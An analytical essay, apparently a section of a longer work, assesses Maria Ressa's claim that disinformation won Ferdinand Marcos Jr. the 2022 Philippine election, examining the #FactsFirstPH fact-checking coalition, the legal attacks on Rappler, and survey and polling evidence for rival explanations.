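In June 2022 the coalition won the award for Most Innovative and Impactful Collaboration at Global Fact, an annual conference of fact-checkers. Baybars Orsek, the director of the network that organises it, said participants voted for the project because it brought such different groups together. The participants were experts on fact-checking judging a design they might want to copy, and they had no better evidence than anyone else about its effect on Filipino voters.

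Ressa has described another result, which the official totals leave out. She told the 2024 conference that the coalition gave TikTok and YouTube lists of thousands of accounts and videos that it had linked to disinformation networks. She said TikTok took down 98% within 36 hours and YouTube took longer. When she pointed this out to YouTube, she said, it replied, "yeah, but they're China". TikTok's parent company is Chinese, while YouTube belongs to Google, which was one of the coalition's backers. Ressa's is the only account of this episode, and she prefaced it by saying she thought her non-disclosure agreement had expired. If her figure is right, one list did more to remove propaganda from TikTok than hundreds of fact-checks could have. It would also mean that a platform removed thousands of items that quickly at the request of a private group, which would worry many people if the group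 were less reputable.

### The petition against fact-checking

In February 2022 Rappler signed an agreement with the Commission on Elections, the state body that runs Philippine elections, to provide fact-checks and information for voters. The Marcos camp questioned the deal. On 7 March the government's chief lawyer, Solicitor General Jose Calida, asked the Supreme Court to void it. Inquirer's *OSG asks SC to void Comelec-Rappler deal* describes Calida as an avowed Marcos supporter and reports his main argument, that letting Rappler flag misleading posts about the election "clearly constitutes prior restraint" on free speech.

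Prior restraint means that the state stops people from saying something before they say it. This part of Calida's case looks weak because, as Rappler replied to the court on 11 April, a fact-checker works on statements that people have already published. Calida also claimed that the deal would let Rappler filter information and censor other news outlets, which Rappler denied. A better objection is that a neutral election authority should be careful about lending its name to one newsroom's verdicts on candidates. Rappler answered that the deal was not exclusive and that the commission had similar ones with other organisations.

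On the day of the petition, acting chair Socorro Inting said the commission had signed the agreement "freely and voluntarily" and would defend it, according to Rappler. But Inting suspended the agreement the next day, ABS-CBN's *Comelec suspends fact-checking partnership with Rappler amid OSG case* (2022) reported. A week later, the Supreme Court gave both sides ten days to comment, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC asks Comelec, Rappler to comment on 'unconstitutionality' of election MOA* (2022).

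Ressa says the court threw the petition out after some months. By then it had probably had its effect, since the suspension was to last until the dispute was settled and was still in force four weeks before the vote. Ressa calls the petition an attempt "to make fact-checking illegal", which describes its reasoning better than its aim. Calida asked the court to cancel one contract, and the coalition kept publishing without it.

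### "It wasn't enough"

The coalition's leaders soon admitted that it had fallen short. On 6 July 2022, two months after the election, Rappler reported a briefing by its head of digital services, Gemma Mendoza (not the political scientist Maria Elize Mendoza, who studied TikTok). She called disinformation a key factor in the result. She said fact-checking partnerships had helped, but many had started late, and the effort was "not really enough to stem the tide". Ressa said in her 2022 keynote that she wished the coalition had existed "years earlier".

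A late start is a plausible explanation for why #FactsFirstPH fell short, since pro-Marcos pages began to multiply in 2014 and the coalition had four months. But Filipino fact-checkers were working before the mesh began in 2022. Rappler checked the Pinoy Rap Radio post in 2018, and Tsek.ph covered the 2019 election. So Ressa's regret makes sense only if the mesh could have spread those earlier fact-checks much further, and to people who would have believed them.

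Gemma Mendoza had doubts about the second part. She described a "whole ecosystem" online in which people no longer listened to mainstream news organisations. In the second half of 2021, pro-Marcos and pro-Duterte pages had stepped up false claims that damaged the media's credibility. Supporters of other candidates kept calling out the Marcoses' lies, but this hardly hurt the network, which she called "impenetrable at the time". If people think Rappler is lying, showing them more of its fact-checks won't help. She wanted to reach them through groups they still trusted in daily life.

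The mesh included churches for much the same reason. But Labiste notes that pro-Marcos accounts also attacked the Catholic Church, accusing it of favouring Robredo. Some trusted groups may have lost a little of the trust that made them useful by joining the fact-checkers.

By June 2024, Ressa's emphasis had shifted. She told the fact-checkers' conference that distribution had been the coalition's "biggest problem", which it had built the mesh to solve. She compared fact-checking to scooping a glass of water from a polluted river, cleaning it and pouring it back while a "factory of lies" upstream goes on polluting. Gemma Mendoza had made a similar point in 2022 when she compared removing posts one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole.

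This diagnosis is more pessimistic than blaming a late start. The coalition could fix a timing problem by beginning sooner before the next election, but if the platforms' design is what spreads falsehoods so widely, an earlier start would only have meant more years of correcting them one at a time. Ressa doesn't choose between the two explanations, and she told the same audience that fact-checkers were "the first line of defense".

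Labiste takes a third position, which may be the most realistic: fact-checking during a campaign may not change voters' minds at all, but she thinks its effects build up if people get used to it between elections. She also wants fact-checkers to press platforms that won't commit to deleting proven disinformation, though she points out that Google and Meta have funded Tsek.ph. Ressa has the same difficulty of criticizing companies that provide funding. She called the technology companies in the room "frenemies", thanking them for their money but telling them they had paid for fact-checking to avoid doing the work themselves.

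### "From hell to purgatory"

Ressa says the Philippines has gone "from hell to purgatory" since Marcos replaced Duterte. Marcos wants to whitewash his family's history, she explained in Life in War's *We’ve gone from hell to purgatory* (2025), but unlike Duterte he cares what the rest of the world thinks. He restored Rappler's accreditation at the presidential palace, and his government arrested Duterte on the International Criminal Court's warrant in March 2025. She added that the country was "very far from ideal" and that the journalist Frenchie Mae Cumpio was still in prison.

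By Ressa's count, the criminal cases against her fell from eleven at the peak to two in June 2024 and one in December 2025. Other organisations cite a total of 23, which covers all legal cases against Ressa, Rappler and her colleagues, according to ICFJ's *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* (2026).

In July 2024 the Court of Appeals overturned the corporate regulator's order to shut down Rappler, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court closed the case after the Solicitor General's office dropped its appeal. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Philippine Supreme Court closes case*, a statement from Ressa's lawyers, lists two remaining matters, one more than Ressa counted: her appeal against a 2020 conviction for cyber libel and separate criminal proceedings over tax.

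The libel case concerns a 2012 article about a businessman, which Rappler published four months before the cybercrime law existed. According to Rappler, prosecutors argued that correcting a typo in 2014 brought the article under the law. Ressa could go to prison for almost seven years. The Solicitor General recommended her acquittal in March 2026, as Asia Sentinel reported in *Philippine Court Erases Final Duterte Bid to Crush Journalist Ressa*. The recommendation does not bind the Supreme Court, and the appeal was still pending in early April.

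Marcos can take only part of the credit. Courts dismissed two other cyber libel cases against Ressa in 2021, while Duterte was still president, after the complainants withdrew. Marcos was president when she was acquitted of five tax charges in 2023, but judges made that decision. The clearest sign of a new attitude in government comes from the Solicitor General's office. Under Calida, it brought nine cases against Rappler, by Rappler's count. It has since dropped one legal fight and recommended that Ressa win another.

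In 2024 Ressa described the coalition's four layers and then said, "And guess what? We moved from hell to purgatory." This could easily be taken to mean that the coalition had helped bring about the change, even though the improvement came under Marcos, and the fact-checkers had spent the campaign correcting falsehoods that flattered him. His conduct in office makes the result look less disastrous for the press than she had feared, but it doesn't refute her account of how he won.

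### Her remedies, and fact-checking since 2022

As a remedy, Ressa and Dmitry Muratov launched a ten-point plan in 2022, which she sums up in three demands. Companies should stop "surveillance for profit", meaning the collection of personal data to target people with messages. They should also remove software biases that harm women and minorities. Societies should support journalism as "an antidote to tyranny".

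She insists that this is not censorship. A crazy neighbour who believes ducks can talk is free to say so, she argues, but he shouldn't get the front page. She wants platforms to change what they promote, and has praised Facebook for temporarily favouring reliable news and slowing the growth of groups around the 2020 US election. By February 2026, in PBS's *Maria Ressa on Trump 2nd Term*, she was arguing for regulation on grounds of safety, because American politicians of both parties already accept that argument when it concerns children.

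Changes to ranking could limit the spread of cheerful propaganda that fact-checkers can't debunk, because a platform can show a video to fewer people without ruling it false. This is the main advantage of Ressa's approach. Its main danger is that someone has to decide what deserves less attention, and an algorithm may not distinguish a sincere fan's tribute to Marcos Sr. from a paid one.

Ressa thinks generative AI has made all this more urgent. Scammers have used fake versions of her face and voice to sell cryptocurrency, and she told Life in War that propagandists now publish articles in bulk so that chatbots will pick them up and repeat them. Rappler has responded with a chat app built on Matrix, an open system that no single company controls. Ressa hopes people will go there for reliable information when the rest of the internet becomes unusable. In December 2025, she said the system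 linked 65 local news outlets.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Ressa told PBS that Facebook had dropped its safeguards, including fact-checking, and that Americans then voted "with more propaganda than facts". She has the order wrong, at least for fact-checking, because Meta announced the change two months after the 2024 presidential election.

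Fact-checking continues in the Philippines. In July 2026 a YouTube channel claimed that the Supreme Court had dismissed a plunder case against Senator Rodante Marcoleta. VERA Files rated this false in *FACT CHECK* (2026), because the case was before a different court, which had issued a warrant for the senator's arrest two days earlier. The article carried a Meta badge, which suggests that the company's partnership with Filipino fact-checkers had continued after its American one ended. The channel, which VERA Files called "notorious for peddling disinformation", was still on YouTube.

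## Other explanations of the result, and the evidence about voters

Sara Duterte was the favourite for president for much of 2021, and Marcos Jr. did best in polls that left her name out. Then she agreed to run for vice-president alongside him. Pulse Asia, a leading polling firm, interviewed 2,400 people in the first week of December, and 53% chose Marcos while 20% chose Robredo, according to ABS-CBN News' *Explaining Bongbong Marcos' high survey ratings*. The firm's director could not recall a lead that big since 1986. McCargo notes that the polls barely changed after that.

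Marcos already had his lead by December 2021, so his supporters' posts in the last five months before the election did not create it, though they may have protected it. If propaganda won him the election, it had most of its effect by then.

### Sara Duterte's voters

In Mindanao, the large southern island where the Dutertes have their base, support for Marcos rose from 8% of voters in September 2021 to 64% in December, according to Pulse Asia figures in Teehankee's *Beyond Nostalgia* (2023). This supports the alliance with the Dutertes as an explanation, because three months is too short for propaganda to change how a region remembers a dictatorship.

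Mindanao has a little under a quarter of the country's voters, so a jump of 56 points there would add about 13 points to Marcos's national figure. He beat Robredo by 31 points, so the alliance must also have helped him elsewhere, or he must have had other advantages. Teehankee reports that Marcos's support rose in every region after the deal. Some of the Mindanao voters may already have liked Marcos but preferred Duterte while she was a possible candidate.

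McCargo notes that Marcos's 14.2 million votes for vice-president in 2016 and Rodrigo Duterte's 16.6 million for president add up to 30.8 million, close to the 31.6 million Marcos received in 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people must have voted for both men in 2016 and are counted twice in the total.

In the strongest claim for the alliance, the political scientist Cleve Arguelles (2022) accepts that the Marcos family's myth-making helped, but thinks it could not have won the election without a bargain among the country's dominant families. Former president Gloria Macapagal Arroyo brokered the alliance between Marcos and Duterte, and the Estrada and Villar families joined the wider coalition.

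The alliance later collapsed. Sara Duterte has kept her Mindanao base as an opposition leader while Marcos's ratings have fallen, according to VERA Files' *Marcos approval rating down, VP Sara up amid impeachment trial*. This is consistent with the idea that part of his 2022 vote came from her family's supporters, though presidents also lose support over inflation and corruption.

### Regions, languages and governors

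Filipino voters have long favoured candidates who share their language or home region, and few other traits divide voters as sharply. In a Pulse Asia survey before the election, 81% of Ilocanos, the Marcos family's language group, planned to vote for Marcos, compared with 9% of Bicolanos, Robredo's group.

Regional loyalty explains who voted for Marcos much better than it explains why he did so much better than in 2016, when he had the same Ilocano background. Teehankee cites an estimate that the home regions of the Marcoses and Dutertes gave him 1.8 million more votes than Robredo gained from hers. That is about a ninth of his winning margin. He also won places such as Metro Manila that had favoured Robredo in 2016.

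Local dynasties may have helped Marcos win. Of the 81 provincial governors, 73 supported him, and governors control networks of mayors and village officials who can deliver votes. One campaigner for Leni Robredo in the northern city of Vigan told McCargo that 70 or 80% of the households he visited refused his leaflets, allegedly because someone had offered village captains money for a "zero-Leni" result. But Marcos was polling above 50% by December 2021, and governors like to back winners, so some of the endorsements were probably a result of his popularity.

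Money doesn't fully explain the result either. In McCargo's roundtable, the sociologist Nicole Curato describes meeting a man in Tacloban, Imelda Marcos's home city, whose sample ballot had come with a few hundred pesos from Imelda's relatives. He had worked out that the local opposition paid more per candidate, but he was still voting for the Marcos side. People there told Curato that the family had been good to them.

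### Disappointment since 1986

The governments that followed the dictatorship promised democracy and clean administration. The historian Lisandro Claudio argues in the same roundtable that by 2022 many voters had stopped believing that honest leaders would make them better off. President Benigno Aquino III, elected in 2010, ran on the slogan that without corruption there would be no poverty. His government then tightened spending controls so much that public works stalled. Robredo used a similar slogan in 2022.

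Pulse Asia asked voters why they had picked their candidate. In 2010, 46% of Aquino's supporters said they chose him because he was not corrupt. In 2022, only 8% of Marcos's supporters cited a clean record, while 20% said he was capable of doing something. Some of them thought all politicians stole and wanted one who would also build things, so they had not necessarily been fooled about the stolen billions.

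Claudio doesn't deny that disinformation played a part, but he thinks focusing on it hides a change in what voters wanted. One difficulty for his account is that a voter who thinks Marcos Sr. built a prosperous country, and wants his son to do it again, may be both disappointed with the present and misinformed about the past.

### Myths older than Facebook

Marcos Sr. was inventing his own history before he became president. He claimed around 30 medals for fighting the Japanese in the Second World War, but the army had awarded him only one, according to Teehankee. Most of the others rested on affidavits he gathered after the war, when he was already a politician. The journalist Sheila Coronel, whom Teehankee cites, argues that this legend helped elect him to Congress and later to the presidency. A flattering biography and a feature film spread it for his 1965 campaign.

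The gold stories are old too. Coronel writes in the roundtable that in the 1990s Imelda Marcos attributed her husband's fortune to treasure looted by a Japanese general. The story of the Tallano family's gold is a newer explanation for the same fortune. Offline, murals in Ilocos Norte still place Marcos Sr. among the heroes of the Philippine Revolution, as New Mandala's *Martial law nostalgia and Ilocano youth reimagining the Marcos legacy* describes, and local museums leave out the plunder.

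Coronel's account is compatible with Ressa's. She also writes that the Marcoses have seeded social media with an alternative history since the early 2010s, and that Facebook gave old lies a new and much larger audience. It is harder to say how much difference the larger audience made, since some of those people had already heard the stories.

### The objection to "brainwashing"

Jonathan Corpus Ong, whose work on influence operations supports Ressa's argument in other ways, objects to how she and others talk about voters. He writes in the roundtable that social media was central to Marcos's success, but not through "technological brainwashing". In a footnote, he cites a video of Ressa discussing the election. He presents it as an example of the liberal assumption that voters are brainwashed.

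Ong thinks this talk revives the old Filipino insult *bobotante*, or "dumb voter". Poor people hear it as contempt, which confirms what populists tell them about the elite. It also draws attention to anonymous trolls and away from the politicians and consultants who hire them. He believes many people willingly embraced the Marcos story because it addressed their grievances. Coronel has similarly criticized accounts in which Filipinos have "either been conned or seduced by the Marcoses".

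Even if Ressa's theory is insulting to voters, it could still be right. And it doesn't require voters to be stupid, since sensible people also believe things that they hear often and seldom hear contradicted. The day before the vote, Ong himself told the investigative newsroom PCIJ (2022) that historical revisionism was the main misinformation narrative of the election. He disagrees with Ressa mostly about whether the online campaign gave people new beliefs or a story they already wanted.

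### Did online content change beliefs about Marcos Sr.?

The best evidence is a series of surveys by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine research institute. Its interviewers read out the same statements about Marcos Sr. in 1986, 1995, 2016 and 2022 to between 1,200 and 2,000 people each time. PhilSTAR Life's *SWS survey shows Marcos Sr. still favorably viewed by Pinoys* (2023) gives the shares who agreed:

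| Statement about Marcos Sr. | Agreed in 1986 | Agreed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| He cared for friends who pocketed government funds | 70% | 20% |
| He was a thief of the nation's wealth | 52% | 19% |
| He was severe, brutal or oppressive | 45% | 23% |
| He defended the poor and oppressed | 39% | 59% |
| He was true to the duties of a patriotic president | 42% | 65% |
| He was a humble president | 41% | 56% |

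*They Never Left* (Tigno, Ducanes and colleagues, 2024) found that most of this large improvement had already happened by 1995, nine years before Facebook existed. That year 55% agreed that Marcos Sr. had defended the poor, compared with 53% in 2016 and 59% in 2022. This measure rose by six points over most of the period in which Ressa says propaganda operations turned him "from a pariah into a hero", and each survey has a margin of error of up to three points.

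Most Filipinos did not see Marcos Sr. as a pariah in 2014, and this is the most damaging evidence against Ressa's account. Punongbayan (2025), an economist who has spent years debunking the "golden age", supports her in *Reclaiming the Past*. He argues that online revisionism in the early 2010s had a head start on scholars, reshaped collective memory and eased the family's return. He is surely right about the head start, but the surveys suggest that much of the reshaping happened before then.

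The polls leave some room for an online effect. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who disagreed with praise of Marcos Sr. fell sharply. This fits the first half of Ressa's theory, in which operators attack the established story until people stop telling it. But in 2022 the pollsters offered "unsure" as an answer for the first time, and some former critics may have chosen it. The new option also makes the fall in the share who called Marcos a thief look bigger than it was.

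Age is another problem for the idea that TikTok misled a generation with no memory of martial law. In 2022 people over 60, who had lived through Marcos Sr.'s rule, were among the most favourable to him.

In 1995 and 2016, people in Mindanao were more likely than Manila residents to call Ferdinand Marcos Sr. a thief. In early 2022, just after Sara Duterte allied with his son, they were less likely to. Tigno and colleagues suggest that the alliance may have contributed to this change. If so, some voters changed their minds about history because their political side had changed. In Ressa's theory, the change in views of history comes first.

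Other research links nostalgia to existing loyalties and discontent. Kim-Leffingwell and Sallenback (2024), in *Mnemonic politics among Philippine voters*, used machine learning and human coders to find tweets about Marcos Jr. that expressed nostalgia for his father. Such tweets were more common in provinces that had backed Rodrigo Duterte in 2016 and among users who complained about their present situation. But Twitter users are not representative of Filipinos, and a tweet doesn't reveal where its author got the idea. *Populist desires, nostalgic narratives* (2025) analyses how leading pro-Marcos YouTubers used emotional storytelling to romanticise the dictatorship, but a close reading of videos can't measure their effect on viewers.

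### Did those beliefs move votes?

In *Continuity, history, and identity*, Dulay, Hicken and colleagues (2023) analysed a nationally representative Pulse Asia survey from shortly before the election. They found that support for Rodrigo Duterte, a positive view of Marcos Sr. and martial law, and language group strongly predicted a vote for Marcos Jr., while age, education and income did not.

The second of those findings supports Ressa's argument. Views of the dictatorship were among the strongest predictors even in a study that gave full weight to Duterte and to region, so disputes over that history probably mattered. Tigno and colleagues found that in 2016, people with a positive view of Marcos Sr. were between 14 and 25 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for his son as vice-president. That comparison doesn't remove the influence of region, so the beliefs themselves probably had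 a smaller effect.

Such a link doesn't show which view came first, since someone who likes Marcos Jr. may think better of his father as a result. The survey also can't show whether a favourable view of martial law came from Facebook, a textbook or an older Ilocano relative. The co-author Anil Menon, interviewed in Blackwood (2023), *Studies analyze Marcos family return to power in the Philippines*, describes both sides trying to frame the past to their own ends. The survey found that the past mattered to voters but didn't identify whose framing had reached them.

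Two other studies examined social media directly. The political scientists Aries Arugay and Justin Keith Baquisal used election surveys from the four months before the vote. Marcos's voters relied more on social media for information than other candidates' voters did, and were "slightly more engaged" in promoting their candidate online and offline, according to UP Diliman's *Social media fueled widespread dissemination of disinformation narratives during the 2022 Philippine* (2024). That is a small difference in engagement to explain a landslide. Arugay and Baquisal think social media was critical to the campaign, but they argue that its stories caught on mainly because of new habits of getting news, earlier political attitudes and old grievances about the years since 1986.

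*Coattailing for Regime Continuity* (2024) reports a survey of 1,500 Filipinos in which people who trusted social media were more likely to vote for Marcos, as were people who supported Duterte and his policies. The sample was not random, so it may not represent the country. Supporting Marcos could also have led people to trust social media, since his supporters had spent months hearing that newspapers and broadcasters were against him.

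All of these studies observe people who had already chosen what to watch and whom to like, and none is an experiment. To tell whether propaganda about martial law changes people's views or attracts those who already agree with it, researchers would need to show it to a random half of a group of undecided voters and compare the two halves' beliefs and votes, preferably some weeks later.

### Would Marcos have won without the online campaign?

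The digital rights organisation DigitalReach made the strongest published claim about social media's effect on the result in its 2023 report, *Operating the Propaganda Machine*. It concluded that Marcos very likely "would not have won were it not for his weaponization of social media". Chi describes the evidence for this in *Social media giants' 'fake news' policies failed to prevent disinformation during 2022*. Networks of accounts reposted material as fast as platforms removed it, Facebook kept accepting money for misleading advertisements, and videos of Marcos as a loving family man broke no rules.

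These are good reasons to think that the platforms failed to control propaganda, but they are not evidence about votes. To judge that Marcos would have lost, DigitalReach needed an estimate of how many people the propaganda persuaded, and Chi reports no such estimate from the study. DigitalReach concedes that social media was not the only cause. It also says that more openness from the platforms could have prevented the outcome, which is an even bolder claim given that Marcos won by 16.6 million votes.

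A finding from Ressa's own newsroom is awkward for this view. Rappler and the data consultancy Nerve analysed more than two million posts from Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and Rappler (2022) reported that the contest between Marcos and Robredo looked much tighter online than in the election results. If online activity produced votes at a steady rate, Robredo should have come much closer to Marcos.

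Some of her supporters made this mistake before the election. They attacked Pulse Asia as biased and preferred forecasts based on Google searches and the mood of social media posts. Those forecasts pointed to a close race, but Pulse Asia was right. Bunquin, who helped map the election online, warns that such research is "not a dipstick of public opinion".

The Rappler and Nerve result doesn't prove that propaganda was useless, however. Robredo had enthusiastic volunteers who posted a great deal, often to people who already agreed with them. A million posts in April 2022 may have less effect than a few thousand that reach the right people over eight years. The finding is evidence against measuring influence by volume, including by the huge view counts that people cite for Marcos.

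The online campaign may have turned a comfortable win for Marcos into a majority without deciding who won. From 1992 to 2016, no winning presidential candidate got more than about 42% of the vote. Marcos could have lost a quarter of his votes and still had a larger share than any of those winners.

### Ressa's best reply

Ressa and her colleagues can answer that the other explanations depend partly on disinformation. On this argument, Sara Duterte would not have joined the ticket if the Marcos name had still been disgraced, and disappointed voters would not have longed for the 1970s if nobody had been telling them how good those years were. At the briefing on the Nerve research, Rappler's Gemma Mendoza called the outcome "in a way, the fruit of years of seeding narratives", Rappler reported. Ong and colleagues likewise argue in *Parallel Public Spheres* that influence operations build on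 the accumulated effects of earlier disinformation.

Marcos himself has offered some support for this. In a video posted shortly after the election, he told his staff and online supporters that the mainstream media had shut him out since 2016, so he had hired a "troll army" of thousands. "That's what kept my political fortunes alive," he said, according to Teehankee, who thinks he was half joking. Marcos had repeatedly denied using trolls. If he was serious, he had more reason than most people to know what he was paying for, but his opinion of why he succeeded isn't proof.

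The reply is plausible, and it fits the polls better than the claim that a burst of lies in 2022 swung the election. The strongest evidence against the reply is that Marcos Jr. won a national Senate race in 2010, four years before Ressa says the operations began, so his name was evidently already acceptable to millions of voters. Rodrigo Duterte also did a lot to make the family respectable offline, above all by allowing Marcos Sr.'s burial in the National Heroes' Cemetery. Curato thinks that by 2019, when Imee Marcos won her Senate seat on Duterte's slate, politicians already saw an alliance with the family as an advantage.

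To support the reply, researchers would need to show that the history people saw online changed their minds before the alliance existed. The best evidence would come from a survey that had questioned the same people repeatedly since about 2014 and recorded what they watched, but it is too late to start one. Researchers could instead compare towns that got cheap mobile internet early with similar towns that got it late, and see whether opinions of Marcos Sr. improved sooner in the first group. The private polling that Sara Duterte's advisers saw in 2021 would be useful evidence about the alliance. Ressa would have a much stronger case if it showed that the Marcos name had recently stopped losing votes outside the north, and that the change was greatest among people who got their history online.
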